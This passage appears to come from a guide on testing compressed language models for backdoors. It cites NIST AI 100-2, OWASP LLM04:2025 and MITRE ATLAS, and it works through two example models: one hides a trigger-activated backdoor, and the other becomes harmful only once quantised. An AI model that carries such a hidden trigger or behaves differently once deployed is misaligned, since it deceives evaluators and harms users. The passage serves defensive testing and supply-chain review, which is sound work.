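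The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, that quantised models inherit the weaknesses of the originals and can add new ones. It adds that a language model can look harmless at full precision but become harmful once quantised, and advises monitoring quantised models continuously.

Monitoring would work better for Model B than for Model A. Model B shows the behaviour on 20% of ordinary requests, so there is an 89% chance that it appears at least once in ten, though somebody still has to notice it, and by then users have seen it. Model A would refuse about 1% of ordinary requests, as the reference does, until someone used the trigger. Pandey and Ye suggest watching for changes in a model's predictions and confidence after quantisation, which could reveal a problem like Model B's before release.

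NIST also recommends judging a defence on several attributes at once, and points out that a method that is better on one and worse on another isn't clearly an improvement. For example, pruning Model A cut the ASR by 86 points but also cut accuracy by 22. AI 100-2 deliberately doesn't cover how organisations should make decisions about such risks, so it doesn't give the pass limits needed for item 5.

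NIST advises treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the application to limit the harm its output can do, which is useful when testing can't settle whether the model has a backdoor. For example, if an agent needs a person's approval before it transfers money, a secret trigger alone can't complete the transfer.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, covers backdoors in its list of the main risks for language-model applications. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* acknowledges that backdoors can be hard to test for. It recommends recording where data came from, tracking dataset versions, attacking the model deliberately to find its weaknesses, and using thresholds to detect unusual outputs. It doesn't specify the thresholds or discuss quantisation or pruning.

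OWASP also has an AI Testing Guide, which it classes as an incubator project. It lists 32 tests for the guide, including tests for supply-chain tampering, poisoned training sets and poisoning during fine-tuning. None of the test titles mentions compression, but a tester could reasonably apply the supply-chain tampering test to a converted model.

MITRE's ATLAS is a framework for classifying threats to AI systems. The Australian guidance maps its advice to the ATLAS category "AI Supply Chain Compromise". A team can use that standard name for a suspected backdoor in a downloaded model, but it still needs test results to support the suspicion.

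A team could combine this advice with the checklist by giving every compressed version its own entry in the model registry. Each entry would list the conversion settings, the counts from items 7 to 9 and the limits the team set beforehand. Model B would then have separate entries for its source and 4-bit versions, and the team would approve neither.
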